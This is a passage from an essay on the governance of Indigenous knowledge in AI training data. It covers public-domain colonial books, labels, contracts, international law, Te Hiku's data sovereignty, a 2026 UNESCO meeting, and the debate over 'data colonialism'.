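Later in 1890, Fewkes published a printed counterpart to the recordings in an American journal. *A Contribution to Passamaquoddy Folk-Lore* contains stories and musical notation. It is now in the public domain and free to download as an e-book, so a developer who collects old books can easily take it without seeing the labels on the library's website.

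### When the book is in the public domain

The men who sang for Fewkes at least knew that he was recording them. A harder case is a colonial official's book that describes a ceremony the official watched, or a remedy the official learnt, without anyone's consent. Even when the book was new, copyright would have given the community little control, because it belonged to the official and protected the wording, not the knowledge. Once the copyright expires, anyone may copy the wording too.

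Other tools can still help, though each leaves a large gap:

| Tool | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Tells users whose knowledge this is and how they want others to treat it | Users may ignore it, and other copies don't have it |
| Contract | Binds a developer who accepts conditions to get the file | Does not bind someone who gets the text elsewhere |
| Library policy | Keeps a sensitive book offline, or requires consultation first | Can't recall scans that other people already hold |
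| International law | Commits governments to protect Indigenous heritage | Rarely gives a community a direct claim against a company |

Labels would help more if software could read them. Developers could then use a label in the file, or in a catalogue they already use, to exclude the book or keep the community's comment next to the official's text. Cleaning software that strips title pages might well remove a label too.

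Contracts can restrict the use of text that copyright does not protect. Harvard already sets conditions for access to its public-domain books, so it could in principle add a condition that a community wanted. However, many of these books are available elsewhere.

Libraries can set such conditions before they scan. The *Protocols for Native American Archival Materials*, which the Society of American Archivists endorsed in 2018, recommend that archives consult the relevant communities about sensitive material. Consulting people about a box of letters is feasible, but a project that scans a million books would first have to find the few thousand that contain such material. Software that searches for ceremonies or medicinal plants could help, but it would also make this material easier to find for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

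Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* quotes, recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their traditional knowledge and oral traditions. Article 11 goes further and calls on states to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. But the declaration is addressed to states and is not a binding treaty. In 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted a treaty on genetic resources and related traditional knowledge, but it covers what patent applicants must disclose, not text for training AI.

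National law can go further. A Peruvian law of 2002 requires companies that profit from Indigenous knowledge of plants and animals to pay into a fund, even if that knowledge entered the public domain up to 20 years earlier. Knowledge published in a colonial-era book would fall far outside that limit. The law of confidence, which the Pitjantjatjara men used against Mountford's book, also works best soon after publication, because material that has been in libraries for a century is no longer confidential. Spano and Zhang conclude that existing law gives Indigenous heritage only limited protection, which is why communities turned to data sovereignty.

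### Has anyone enforced these rules?

There is no well-known case of a community enforcing a knowledge label or a licence of this kind against an AI developer in court. Te Hiku's disputes with Lionbridge and OpenAI involved public criticism, not a court ruling. Tarkowski calls enforcement an open question for the African licence, because someone has to find out who is using the data before anyone can ask them for a contribution.

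Developers rarely disclose their training data, which makes violations hard to detect. Even proven copying might not violate a licence. Creative Commons states that its licences do not regulate uses that the law allows without permission. If other courts follow Judge Alsup in treating training on books as fair use, a community that relied only on copyright probably could not stop an American company from training on lawfully obtained recordings. The community would need a contract that the company had accepted.

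A community can enforce its terms more easily when it holds the data itself. Te Hiku runs its own computers in Kaitaia, so it can refuse requests for the archive and presumably cut off users who break the rules. This works because nobody else has the recordings, so it would not protect books that are already widely held.

### The September 2026 meeting

On 22 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly in New York, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre on data and government, held a meeting about shared governance. The GovLab (2026) announced it as a 90-minute working lunch on the partnerships and investments Indigenous communities would need. The organisers favour data commons, which The Living Library describes as arrangements that let communities decide together how others may manage, access and use their data.

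UNESCO published its conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), UNESCO calls for Indigenous peoples to take part in decisions from the start of a system's design and for long-term support for Indigenous-led projects. The three organisers are also launching a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six such projects.

The meeting imposed no obligations on Microsoft or any other developer. AIthropology Lab points out that a technology company helped convene a discussion of the terms on which companies may use Indigenous data. Microsoft had a part in the Harvard and British Library book collections, so it could do more for communities by agreeing to check such collections with them than by training a handful of projects.

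A single international model might also become another form of pressure from above by imposing one set of rules on everyone, as Indigenous specialists including Maui Hudson of Local Contexts warned at an earlier GovLab webinar summarised by The Living Library. The specialists also wanted large institutions to act on their promises. Some of these projects may produce valuable archives, but even six successful ones would cover very few of the world's Indigenous languages.

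### Small data and general models

Te Hiku's speech model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1.55 billion for the largest versions of Whisper. A more recent Māori project needed less data than Te Hiku's. Telkom University (2026) reports that the researchers Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of good recordings, although such projects typically use hundreds. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78 per cent and can run offline on an ordinary computer.

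These results show that a community can build useful tools from carefully chosen data and keep control of them. But speech software needs data about how words sound, not about a town's history. A chatbot that answers questions about history, medicine and local government needs far more text than most communities have, so they would probably have to start from somebody else's model, as Norway's library did. Even Te Hiku relies on NVIDIA's chips and software.

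Letting a chatbot search an archive instead of training on it may also suit communities that want to keep control of it. The chatbot could quote an elder on a river's name only if the community's rules allowed it.

However, if communities withhold good Māori text, developers may instead use translations like those in FLEURS, which contain errors, and people who rely on general chatbots will get worse Māori. Duncan and colleagues worry that such errors will spread. A community could reduce this harm by publishing a small, carefully checked sample for testing while keeping most of its recordings private.

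### Is taking data colonial in itself?

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two communications scholars, have argued for almost a decade that large technology companies practise "data colonialism". In *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), they identify two features of colonialism: an elite seizes valuable resources around the world, and a way of thinking makes the seizure seem justified. They see both features in AI companies, which train on writers' and artists' work and use large amounts of land and natural resources.

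The historian Quinn Slobodian has replied that "colonialism" is at best a loose metaphor here and distracts from ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still organises the world economy, but argue that it grew out of colonial seizures and that the present continues this history without copying it exactly.

Their definition is very broad. If training on creative work without permission is colonial, American novelists are colonised too. Niigaan Sinclair makes a simpler charge in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity* (2026), calling AI "basically theft" because it uses people's creations without their consent. That objection does not depend on a theory of colonialism and would apply equally to a novelist in Boston and an elder in Kaitaia.

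Data also differs from land, because a tribe still has its language after a company copies recordings of it but can no longer farm land it has lost. Jones nevertheless told ITU that "data is the new land". His comparison is strongest where a colonial government suppressed a language and a company later sells products in that language to the descendants of people who were forbidden to speak it. The company may then take customers and income that could have supported the language's revival.

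A company that obtains its data fairly may still produce a model that describes a place unfairly, and the reverse is also possible. A developer could pay for every page of an old colonial newspaper and produce a model that repeats the government's view, or train on Spivak's essay without permission and produce one that can answer questions about the rani.
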